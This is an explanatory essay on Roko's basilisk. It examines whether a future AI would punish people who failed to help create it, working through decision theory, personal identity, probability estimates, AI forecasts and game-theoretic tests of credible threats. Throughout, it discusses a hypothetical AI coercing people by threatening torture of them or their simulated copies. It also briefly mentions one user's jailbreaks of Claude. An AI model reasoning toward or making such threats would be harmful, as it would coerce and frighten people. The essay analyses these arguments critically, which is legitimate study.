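# Roko's basilisk and other threats of punishment by a future AI: how to judge the arguments and why they persuade some people

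## What the arguments claim and the ideas they use

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it was possible but did too little to bring it about. A user called Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. It was later named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. A 1988 story by David Langford had already used the word for an image that destroys the minds of people who look at it. Similarly, on Roko's reasoning, just hearing the argument puts a person in danger.

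Roko's basilisk is the best-known of a small family of arguments that a person should do something now because a future AI will punish those who don't or reward those who do. The version most people have met reaches the opposite conclusion from Roko's, so it helps to identify the exact argument before judging it.

### Roko's original argument

In Roko's post, the AI that would punish people was the one his readers hoped for. Many of them worried about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss, and thought that a superintelligence with the right goals could remove them. Some gave money to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that worked toward building one. Yudkowsky had proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for such an AI. Under this hypothetical procedure, an AI would pursue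 what people want while leaving room for their values to improve.

An AI like that would have a strong reason to want to exist sooner. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* notes that more than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence might have saved them. Donations bring the date forward. The AI cannot ask people in the past to donate, but they can try to predict what it will do, and if they predict that it will punish people who gave too little, they have a motive to give. So, Roko suggested, the AI may have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their entire disposable income. He thought this was unjust, but the sort of injustice that a utilitarian, who counts only the total of good and bad consequences, would commit.

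Someone who has never heard of these ideas cannot respond to the threat, so punishing them would gain the AI nothing. In the passage that RationalWiki preserves from the post, Roko imagined a future of plenty for everyone who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those already giving. According to LessWrong's own wiki page on the affair, thinking the argument through increases the danger, because the threat works only through the victim's mental picture of the AI, and a person who has followed the argument is more likely to get that picture right. Roko wrote that even giving more out of fear was not a safe way out, since a person who reasons like that is a more likely target.

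Roko drew two practical conclusions. The first was that an individual donor could escape the threat cheaply by buying a lottery ticket with a firm resolve to give away all the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so the donor would win in some branch. Roko proposed that this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

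Roko's other conclusion was that nobody should build an AI with CEV as its goal if it would behave this way. He explained this in the discussion under the post, where a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates and raise no money. Roko agreed and replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted to replace CEV with a goal that would not allow the AI to use punishment against people working on existential risk.

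### How the conclusion turned round

In the popular version, the AI will punish people who do not help to build it, so people should help. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) collects examples of this version. *Business Insider* told its readers that they had better help the robots, and the website Outer Places said Roko had claimed that everyone should be working to appease an all-powerful AI.

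Bensinger traced the error to confusing a conditional statement, "if P then Q", with an argument, "P, therefore Q". Here P is "someone builds an AI of this design" and Q is "people who knew and gave too little suffer for it". Roko asserted the conditional, found Q intolerable, and concluded that P should not happen. The popular version takes the same conditional but adds that P will happen, which leaves the reader trying to avoid the punishment. Similarly, "If you hire that manager, he will bully anyone who voted against him" is usually a reason not to hire the manager. It becomes a reason to vote for him only if he is certain to be hired.

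Bensinger was defending LessWrong against its critics, so his account would call for caution if it stood alone, but RationalWiki, one of the sources he was criticising, reports the same comment about replacing CEV. He could not find any example of anyone using Roko's argument to raise money. RationalWiki had described the basilisk as "an argument used" for that purpose without saying who had used it, and he suspected that other outlets then repeated the claim from there. Yudkowsky had by then deleted the post and banned the subject, so for several years the people who knew what Roko had concluded were in a poor position to correct anyone. The post itself also contributed a little to the confusion, because its lottery scheme was a way to satisfy the AI's demand, and a reader who missed the comments could easily take the whole post as advice on appeasement.

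The popular version still circulates. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), the columnist Albert Burneko described the basilisk as the claim that it is wise to work in good faith to bring the AI into existence. He objected that this treats the future as already settled, as though people could not decide together to refuse a technology that might kill them. This is a good objection to the popular version, but not to Roko's original argument, because Roko's conclusion relied on people being free to refuse.

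Both versions rely on the same intermediate claim, that a future AI would have reason to punish people for what they failed to do before it existed. If that claim is false, the popular version loses its threat and Roko loses his complaint against CEV. Even if it is true, the threat doesn't settle whether people should comply or stop the AI from being built.

### Pascal's wager and other relatives

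Writers on the basilisk almost always bring up Pascal's wager. Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) makes the comparison in its title and treats such thought experiments as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, offered a prudential reason to believe in God rather than evidence that God exists. He argued that believing is the better bet because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. The popular version of the basilisk is also a wager argument, meaning one in which a large enough reward or punishment settles what to do even though it is improbable.

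Roko's basilisk relies on a threatened punishment, whereas Pascal's wager in its standard form relies on a promised reward. Scholars disagree about whether Pascal assigned infinite misery or only a finite loss to the person who wagers against God. Pascal's argument also applies the same possible outcomes to everyone, whereas Roko's AI spares the ignorant. God's existence doesn't depend on what the gambler decides, but the AI will exist only if enough people build it, so anyone who gives in to the threat slightly raises the chance that an AI will exist to carry it out. Pascal's wager also has no counterpart to the dilemma in The Conversation's account of the popular version of the basilisk, which is a choice between helping to create the being that makes humanity obsolete and risking its eternal punishment.

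Other related arguments replace the punishment with a reward. A reader commenting on LessWrong's wiki page asked about an AI that helps everyone who tried to create it and leaves the rest alone. Another reader, commenting under Bensinger's essay, joked that anyone frightened by the basilisk had struck a bad deal and should hold out for a vast reward in return for a small, half-hearted effort. Suppose 0 is how well off a person would be if the AI never existed. A threat might leave a helper at 0 and a refuser at −100, while an offer might leave a helper at +100 and a refuser at 0. The gap is 100 in both cases, so a person who only compares helping with refusing has equal reason to help. But only the threat leaves the refuser worse off than if the AI had never existed. One of the main disputes about the basilisk is whether a sensible agent should respond to threats and offers in the same way.

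A milder fear has appeared more recently. In *Basilisk-lite*, the LessWrong user datawitch (2026) described people who avoid using AI models because future models might hold a grudge over how they treated present ones, for example by swearing at a chatbot or editing its memories. datawitch considered the fear much exaggerated, partly because of how current versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, responded when asked to review old transcripts of such treatment. Claude condemned datawitch's jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) but objected less to the rest. One user's conversations are weak evidence about how future systems will behave. The case is mainly useful as a contrast with Roko's threat, because a future AI could hold a grudge without trying to influence the past, and fearing one doesn't require the theoretical assumptions that Roko's threat depends on.

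### Expected value, threats and precommitment

One idea the arguments use is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Pascal gives the example of a coin toss that costs $1 to play and pays $3 for heads and nothing for tails. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1), or 50 cents, and a player who cares only about money should play. If heads paid $2, the expected value would be zero, and playing would be no better or worse for that player than not playing.

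The same calculation shows how a wager argument gets its force. Some months after the affair, Roko wrote that he wished he had never come across these ideas, and he put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500. At that probability, if the punishment is as bad as losing 10,000 units of whatever a person values, the expected loss is 10,000 ÷ 500, or 20 units. If helping the AI removes the danger completely, it is worth giving up 15 units to help, but not 25. If the punishment is a million units instead, the expected loss is 2,000, far more than any ordinary sacrifice. Nobody has measured the punishment, so anyone making the argument can assume one large enough to reach the conclusion they want.

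All this assumes that the threat is credible, meaning that whoever makes it would have a reason to carry it out after a refusal, or is bound to do so. Many threats aren't credible. Suppose an extortionist demands $100 from a shopkeeper and threatens to smash his window. Smashing it would cost the extortionist $20 in trouble and risk, while walking away would cost him nothing. If he cares only about money and will never deal with anyone on this street again, he will walk away after a refusal, so a shopkeeper who can work this out won't pay.

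The extortionist can change this calculation by precommitting, which means binding himself in advance to an action he might not choose when the time comes. Suppose he hires a thug who will smash the window unless the $100 arrives, and he has no way to call the thug off. The threat is now credible. If nine in ten shopkeepers pay, he makes an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20, or $88 per shop. If none pay, he loses $20 per shop and would have done better to make no threat. Whether he gains from precommitting therefore depends on how his victims respond.

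Roko's argument therefore depends heavily on the word "precommitted". The extortionist can show his commitment by introducing the shopkeeper to the thug, but an AI that does not exist yet cannot show anyone anything, so people must infer its commitments by guessing how it will reason. The argument bases that guess on decision theory, particularly a puzzle about playing a game against oneself.

### The copy and the two boxes

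In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. But if both players reason this way, they get $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

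If the other player is an exact copy, who reasons in the same way and will reach the same decision, only two outcomes remain possible, $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating seems obviously right, but causal decision theory (CDT), the theory of rational choice most widely held among specialists, recommends defecting. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. The copy is in another room and nothing the agent does can affect it, so the earlier argument for defecting still applies. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign that the copy cooperates but does not cause the copy to do so.

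Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has the same structure. Transparent box A contains $1,000, and opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only B or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B. If she expected the agent to take both, she has left B empty.

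| | The predictor expected B alone | The predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT, the agent should take both boxes. The million is either in box B or not, and in each case taking both yields $1,000 more. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand, which here is taking B alone. Given that the agent takes B alone, there is a 99% chance that the million is there, for an expected value of $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000.

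Logical decision theories also recommend taking B alone, but for a different reason. They tell an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky had proposed one, timeless decision theory, by the time Roko wrote, and the cryptographer Wei Dai developed another, updateless decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a later one, functional decision theory (FDT), using the example of two pocket calculators. If two working calculators both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. An accurate predictor has something like a second calculator for the agent's decision. The agent should therefore compare a world in which its procedure yields "B alone" and the predictor foresaw this with a world in which the procedure yields "both" and she foresaw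 that. By the same reasoning, the agent cooperates with its copy.

EDT and FDT differ when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. An example is a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Simple EDT recommends abstaining, because wanting to smoke and doing so would be evidence of the lesion, though its defenders have more elaborate versions that avoid this result. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because the lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning. Likewise, a mere correlation between donors and future AIs would not give a logical decision theorist any reason to act on the basilisk argument. One party would have to model the other well.

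Philosophers have not settled whether it is rational to take only B or both boxes. People who take only B point out that they end up rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the predictor has rigged the game to reward irrationality, and that by the time of the choice the extra $1,000 is free. The two camps partly agree. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent following CDT would bind itself to take only B if it had the chance before the prediction, because doing so would cause the million to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar compromise on the CDT side, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. The two camps still disagree about whether an agent who never had the chance to bind itself should act as though it had.

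The basilisk argument depends on the same point, with the AI as the agent in front of the boxes. LessWrong's page explains it with Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, who lives later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the program. Suppose Bob follows CDT. By the time he acts, Alice has already made her decision, so he would lose something by punishing her and cause nothing he wants. He therefore doesn't punish her, and Alice, who can see this in his program, keeps her money. But suppose Bob follows a logical decision theory. He may then treat Alice's accurate prediction as a second calculator running his own procedure, and reason that if the procedure punishes, Alice will have foreseen this and paid him. Bob's loss from punishing her corresponds to the $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up, and her payment corresponds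 to the million.

A threat of this kind is called an acausal threat. It works because the target predicts the threatener, without receiving any message or other causal influence from it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is assumed to be skilled, and readers usually imagine her as far cleverer than the person choosing. In Roko's case, a human donor has to predict a superintelligence that nobody has designed, without the source code that Alice had.

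### A good reason and an effective push

It is easy to confuse whether such an argument gives a good reason to act with whether it moves people to act or worry. It gives a good reason if its premises are true, or likely enough, and its conclusion follows from them. An argument can do either without the other. RationalWiki reports that some readers suffered serious distress from basilisk-like ideas while being fairly sure that the problem was silly, and Roko mentioned a person at the Singularity Institute who had nightmares about it. Their fear doesn't strengthen the case for the AI, and other people's indifference doesn't refute the basilisk, since most people are indifferent to sound arguments too.

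People's reactions bear on the logic of the argument in only one way, as part of the evidence on whether the threat would be worth making. As with the extortionist's thug, the AI's threat is worth making only if enough of its targets give in. If people respond to threats of torture by fighting back, as Roko's commenter expected, an AI whose goal is to exist sooner has a reason not to make them. A person's fear is still no sign that the threat is real.

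A reader can begin checking an argument of this family by writing out its premises, since the popular retellings leave most of them unstated. The next questions are whether a future AI would carry out the threat and then whether, even if it would, the person threatened has reason to comply. If some small probability of punishment remains, the reader has to weigh it against the size of the punishment, and then against rival threats and promises from other possible AIs that would want something different. The questions of how many people the argument persuades, why it persuades them and not others, and what to say to someone who is frightened by it are best left until after these steps.

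## Stating the argument premise by premise

In some retellings of the popular version, the AI can also punish the dead by torturing copies of them. The premises below state that version, and each assumes that the ones above it are true. "The reader" is anyone who has just heard the argument.

1. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task, will exist.
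2. It will be able to find the reader or, if the reader has died, to reconstruct them as a copy, probably a computer simulation.
3. What happens to the copy matters to the reader in the way their own future does.
4. The AI will have a policy of punishing people who knew about it and did not help to create it.
5. It will have this policy because of how people like the reader respond to the prospect of punishment.
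6. The reader can tell now what the AI would count as helping.

If all six premises are true, the reader has a reason to help. The strength of that reason depends on how bad the punishment would be and how much the reader would have to give up to help.

The conclusion doesn't strictly need premise 5, since an AI that punished people out of spite would also be worth appeasing. The premise is on the list because the argument uses it to explain why the AI would have such a policy and why it would spare people who had never heard of it.

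Most retellings skip premise 6. Helping might mean giving money, writing code or recruiting others, and several companies are competing to build the most capable AI. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, by the blogger Siggy, the AI wants people to give all their money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, so someone who donated in 2010 to comply could no longer be sure they had helped.

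### How the probabilities combine

The probability that all six premises are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. If each of these is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so a reader who finds every step very likely should think the whole argument only slightly more likely than not to be right. At 0.5 each, the product is about 1.6%, and at 0.1 each, it is one in a million.

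Siggy writes that people on LessWrong believed all the premises of the basilisk but not necessarily the basilisk itself. Whether or not this describes the site fairly, the position is consistent. Someone can believe each of the six premises with 80% confidence, but if the premises are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 26%.

Two careful people can end up much further apart than that. Ana and Ben are invented, and so are their numbers.

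| Premise, given those above it | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A superintelligence will exist | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 2. It can find or reconstruct the reader | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3. The copy's fate matters like the reader's own | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4. It punishes those who knew and did not help | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 5. It does so because of how such people respond | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 6. The reader can tell what counts as helping | 0.7 | 0.1 |
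| All six | 0.19 | 0.000027 |

Ana's total is about 1 in 5 and Ben's about 1 in 37,000. Suppose they both think the punishment would be as bad as losing 10,000 units of what they value, and that helping costs 20 units and removes the danger. Helping saves Ana an expected 1,900 units, so she helps. It saves Ben about a quarter of a unit, so he doesn't. (He would change his mind if the punishment were worse than about 740,000 units, which is a problem of its own.)

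Ana and Ben both multiplied correctly and drew the right conclusion from their own numbers. They may still not be equally reasonable, because the arithmetic can't show whether Ana had good grounds for giving premise 4 even odds. It does show that they hardly differ about whether a superintelligence will exist. Most of the gap between their results comes from premise 4, where Ana's number is 25 times Ben's, and from premises 3 and 6.

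In this sense the argument depends on a shared framework. Ana already thinks that a mind is a pattern a computer could run, and that a future AI might reason as logical decision theories recommend. Someone who lacks those beliefs can follow every step without being persuaded. Siggy adds that Roko's AI has no more reason to threaten people who reject these ideas than people who have never heard of them.

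### Is a simulated copy the same person?

The argument uses copies because the reader may be dead by the time the AI exists. As Siggy pointed out in the comments, the AI could torture the original if the reader were still alive. Premise 3 makes the copy's pain the reader's own problem. It also assumes that a simulation can feel pain. If running a program produces no experiences, even an exact copy would not suffer.

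On psychological-continuity views of personal identity, a later person is me if their mental life continues mine through overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. In John Locke's classic seventeenth-century example, a prince's consciousness moves into a cobbler's body, and the person in that body is then the prince. A simulation with all the reader's memories and character is therefore a serious candidate for being the reader. Some versions of the view require the mental life to continue in the same brain, which rules out any simulation. Others allow it to continue through any reliable process, such as a detailed scan of a preserved brain. Even on these versions, a copy the AI pieced together from emails and photographs would be doubtful, because the AI would have to invent everything nobody had recorded.

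Owlmirror, a commenter on Siggy's post, turned this into a dilemma. Roko's AI is in a hurry because people it could have saved die every day. If it can reconstruct the dead accurately, it can save them anyway and has no need to hurry. If it can't, the person it tortures won't be the reader. Owlmirror also saw a way out of the dilemma. Accurate copies might be possible only from living or well-preserved brains. The AI would then have a reason to hurry, because most of the dead would be lost, but it could punish only people who were alive or frozen when it arrived. The AI might also want to exist sooner for other reasons, such as to relieve the suffering of the living. So the dilemma doesn't refute the argument, but it shows why the probabilities have to be conditional. The better the AI is at bringing back the dead, the less it gains from existing sooner, so someone who raises their probability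 for premise 2 may have to lower their probability for premise 4.

Duplication is a harder problem for psychological views, because an AI that can run one copy of a person can run a thousand. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the 1950s that two copies of a person cannot both be that person, since they are not the same person as each other, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. A common response is that people survive only if they have exactly one successor. On that view, the reader would not be among the victims if the AI ran a second copy, but it would be strange to stop fearing torture on learning that there would be two victims instead of one.

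On bodily views, a person is a living human animal, or at least goes wherever their brain goes. The reader's body and brain are gone by the time the AI runs its simulation, so the punishment falls on somebody else. Williams later supported this side with a case in which you are told that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that a surgeon will first replace all your memories with another person's. Most people would still be terrified, which suggests that fear for oneself follows the body. The usual reply is that most people also think they would go with their brain if a surgeon transplanted it into a new body. That may count against identifying a person with the whole body, but it does little to support the basilisk argument, because a simulation contains no part of the reader's brain.

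Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological connection and continuity, whatever produces them, rather than identity. He imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He thought someone who knew all the physical and psychological facts would learn nothing more by being told whether the replica "really" was the traveller. A reader who agrees can't take comfort in saying "that won't be me", because the torture of a faithful copy would be about as bad, in the way that matters, as their own torture in old age. Connection comes in degrees, so a crude copy would call for less concern. Parfit also thought it defensible to conclude that nobody has reason to be specially concerned about their own future. He reported that his view had made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about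 other people.

Siggy denies being the same person even as Siggy's own future self. In Siggy's view, selfishness is irrational but necessary, though people can easily do without selfish concern for a copy in the far future. They might still pity the copy, as they would any victim. But if pity is the motive, it doesn't matter that the copy resembles the reader, and another commenter, PaulBC, remarked that the AI might have more success threatening an innocent bystander.

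### The reader as the simulation

One variant of the argument doesn't depend on whether a copy would be the same person as the original. As the commenter Callinectes explained it, people can't tell whether they are the original or a copy that the AI is about to punish, and whoever is having this thought now is the one who would suffer. The variant also relies less on unusual decision theories. If the AI runs a copy to see what it does and punishes the copy for refusing, the refusal causes the punishment in the ordinary way, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to comply.

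Suppose the AI runs 999 copies of the reader's present moment, and nothing in the experience distinguishes them from the original. A reader who was certain of this would put their chance of being a copy at 999 in 1,000. A more typical reader might think there was only a 1% chance that the AI would ever run the copies. By one method of reasoning, that reader's chance of being a copy is just under 1%. By another, a hypothesis becomes more likely in proportion to the number of people it places in the reader's situation, so the chance is about 91%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right. The second has the awkward result that imagining an AI with more copies raises the chance further, unless the reader considers that AI correspondingly less likely to begin with.

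Under either rule, the variant still requires an AI with a policy of punishment. It also requires a stronger version of premise 2, because the AI has to simulate the reader's surroundings as well as the reader, in enough detail that nothing looks wrong.

### Does a long list make the total too low?

Yudkowsky has warned that splitting a claim into stages can make it look much less likely than it is, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his account and replies to it. One of Yudkowsky's examples comes from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each about even odds and got 2%, the same calculation as the 0.5 case above, but Trump won the nomination.

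Yudkowsky identified several mistakes. People don't update enough as they go down the list. If Trump has survived four stages, the forecaster's picture of the race was probably wrong, and the fifth stage should look easier. People also forget that the outcome may be reached in other ways. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list will bring the overall probability of anything close to zero, which tempts a sceptic to keep adding stages.

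His other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, with people frozen after death one day being revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, that he saw no other route worth counting, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He agreed that it is hard to update far enough on an imagined success. But he defended multiplying the probabilities of stages, because people who estimate what share of potential customers will buy do better that way than by guessing the total. He also thought two examples were too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

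Both of them have a point, and the six premises can be checked for each fault. The first possible fault is the number of stages. Someone who gives premise 2 a probability of 0.8 could split it into four smaller steps, give each of those 0.8 as well, and end up with 0.41. The steps would have to average about 0.95 to match the original 0.8, so a mismatch like this is a sign that splitting the premise has distorted the estimate.

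Updating matters less here than it did for Trump. If premises 1 to 3 turned out to be true, LessWrong's early users would have been right about some surprising things, and their other ideas would deserve more respect. But those premises are about what an AI could do and what a person is, so they are little evidence of what an AI would want to do, which is the subject of premise 4.

Reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make the overall estimate too high. If premise 4 deserves a probability of one in a million, a reader who gives it 0.02 because anything lower feels arrogant overestimates the basilisk's probability by a factor of 20,000. The list of premises does leave out some other routes to punishment. An AI might punish people out of spite, or the reader might still be alive when it arrives. The second possibility has become more important as forecasts of AI's arrival have moved earlier.

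### The first premise in late 2026

In 2010 many people would have rejected premise 1. Forecasters now disagree mainly about the date. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the answer as 2061 in the first survey and 2042 in the latest. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers had answered it in December 2024. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts wasn't sure why the two answers were so far apart.

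Other groups have asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI less capable than superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined it as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI existed, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using a different definition, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

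The shortest forecasts date from November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicting that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI able to replace the researchers would arrive in 2027 at a little under 50%.

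There are reasons to doubt dates this early. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. But forecasts of later dates have a poor record too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. Assigning a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 to a superintelligence this century is now unremarkable.

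This doesn't make premises 4, 5 or 6 any more likely. Each already assumes that the AI exists, so anyone who raises their probabilities because AI is advancing quickly is counting the same evidence twice. If Ben became certain of premise 1, his total would only rise from 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 33,000. Evidence about the goals of the AIs that companies are building could change his estimate for premise 4, but a forecast of when AI will automate office work isn't evidence about whether it would punish anyone.

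An early date makes more difference to Ben than certainty does, because an AI that arrives in his lifetime would not need a copy of him. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that he will be alive when it arrives and that it will be able to find him. The combined probability of premises 2 and 3 then rises from 0.03 to about 0.71, and his total rises to about 1 in 1,600. Helping would now save him an expected 6.4 units, which is still less than the 20 he would lose by helping. The saving is this small mainly because he gave premise 4 a probability of 0.02. With Ana's 0.5 instead, helping would save him about 160 units, and he would have reason to do it.

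## Checking whether a future AI would carry out the threat

Premises 4 and 5 are about motive. An AI might be able to find or reconstruct everyone who failed to help it and still have no reason to hurt them. In the 1950s and 1960s, game theorists, who were mostly concerned with nuclear threats, worked out how to test whether someone would have a reason to carry out a threat.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling treated a threat as a commitment to do something if the other side refuses, even though the threatener would by then prefer not to do it. He pointed out that a threat, unlike a promise, is a burden to its maker when it fails rather than when it works. For example, an extortionist who threatens to smash shop windows never has to do so if all his victims pay.

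In a 1959 lecture on blackmail, Daniel Ellsberg considered how sure a victim must be that a threat will be carried out before giving in makes sense. Suppose an extortionist demands $100 from a shopkeeper and threatens to smash a window that would cost $500 to replace. The shopkeeper does better to pay if the chance of a smashed window after refusing is above 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It is only 0.2% for someone who could avoid losing 10,000 units by giving up 20. A blackmailer therefore doesn't need to make the punishment certain, but the victim still has to work out whether the risk is above the threshold.

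### A game with two moves

Suppose a person decides whether to help create the AI. The AI then comes to exist either way, sees what the person did, and decides whether to punish a refusal. To use invented numbers, suppose help raises the AI's payoff by 100 units and punishing someone lowers it by 1.

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person helps | −20 | +100 |
| The person refuses and the AI spares them | 0 | 0 |
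| The person refuses and the AI punishes them | −10,000 | −1 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. In one, the person helps and the AI plans to punish any refusal. The person would lose by refusing, and the AI loses nothing from its plan because it never has to carry it out. In the other, the person refuses and the AI plans to spare everyone.

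In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which game theorists call subgame perfection. Each plan must be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points it won't reach if both sides follow their plans. Only the second equilibrium passes this test. In the first, if the person did refuse, the AI would get 0 for sparing them and −1 for punishing them, so it would spare them.

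An AI following CDT spares the person because the person's decision is already in the past, which is also why Bob spared Alice under CDT. The AI would spare the person even if it would lose only a thousandth of a unit by punishing them. Someone who can predict this has no reason to give up 20 units.

### Reputation and binding devices

In real life, threateners often carry out threats at a loss, partly for the sake of their reputation. In 1978 Selten imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns and a possible competitor in each. A price war in one town loses money but might frighten off competitors in the others. In the last town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it won't fight. Competitors can work this out, so fighting in the second-last town is pointless too, and so on back to the first. Selten didn't find this convincing as advice and thought he would fight in the early towns himself.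 Other economists showed in 1982 that he could be right if competitors suspected, even slightly, that the chain liked fighting.

A reputation for carrying out threats would be much less useful to the basilisk, because once it exists, it no longer needs to threaten people into creating it. It might still want people to believe its threats in general, but punishing people for defying a demand that Roko and his readers made on its behalf would be an odd way to convince them. If it wanted something from people who were still alive, it could demand it directly and punish those who refused.

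A binding device, like the extortionist's thug, has to be in place before the victim decides, and an AI can't bind itself before it exists. Its builders could write a rule of punishment into its code and publish it, but that would be an ordinary threat from identifiable people. The commenter on Roko's post had already suggested how the public would respond to such a threat.

An AI might also rewrite its own way of making decisions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works out which changes CDT would recommend. In its example, an AI is about to be copied and to play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, with 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the AI rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If the AI hasn't made the change by then, CDT recommends against making it after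 the copying, because changing one copy no longer affects the other. In general, such an AI would prepare itself for Newcomb-like problems that begin after the change, but not for those that began before it. Roko's victims decide before the AI exists, so their case always began before any change the AI could make. An AI that started with CDT could therefore become very good at threatening people in its future and still have no reason to punish anyone for the past.

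### Alice, Bob and the source code

The threat therefore needs an AI that reasons differently from the start. Soares and Fallenstein describe two ideas behind updateless decision theory, and the AI needs both. The first is to choose a policy, a rule assigning an action to everything the agent might observe, and to follow it even when the observation makes the action look pointless. The second is to treat other people's accurate predictions of the policy as depending on it, even if those predictions were made earlier. With only the first idea, the AI would compare policies by their causal effects and find that none affects people who have already decided. Soares and Fallenstein add that nobody had yet turned the second idea into satisfactory mathematics.

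Simple EDT doesn't give the AI a reason to carry out the threat either. By the time the AI acts, it already knows that the person refused, so punishing them can't be evidence that they complied.

Suppose Bob uses both ideas and the payoffs are the same as in the table. He is choosing between two policies, and Alice will know which one he chose because she has read his program. If his policy is never to punish, she keeps her 20 units and Bob gets nothing. If his policy is to punish her unless she pays, she would lose 10,000 by refusing, so she pays, and Bob gets 100 without having to spend the 1 unit on punishing her. Bob therefore chooses the second policy.

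The example assumes that Alice is certain Bob will exist and can work out what his program would do in a situation that never arises. It assumes that Bob knows all this about her. It also assumes that Alice pays when she meets such a program, which a sensible Alice might refuse to do.

This reasoning works even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. In Newcomb's problem, taking only box B has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. But the prediction does have to affect what she puts in box B. If she fills it for everyone, an agent following FDT takes both boxes. Such an agent takes one box, or carries out a threat, only when someone else's behaviour depends on whether it would.

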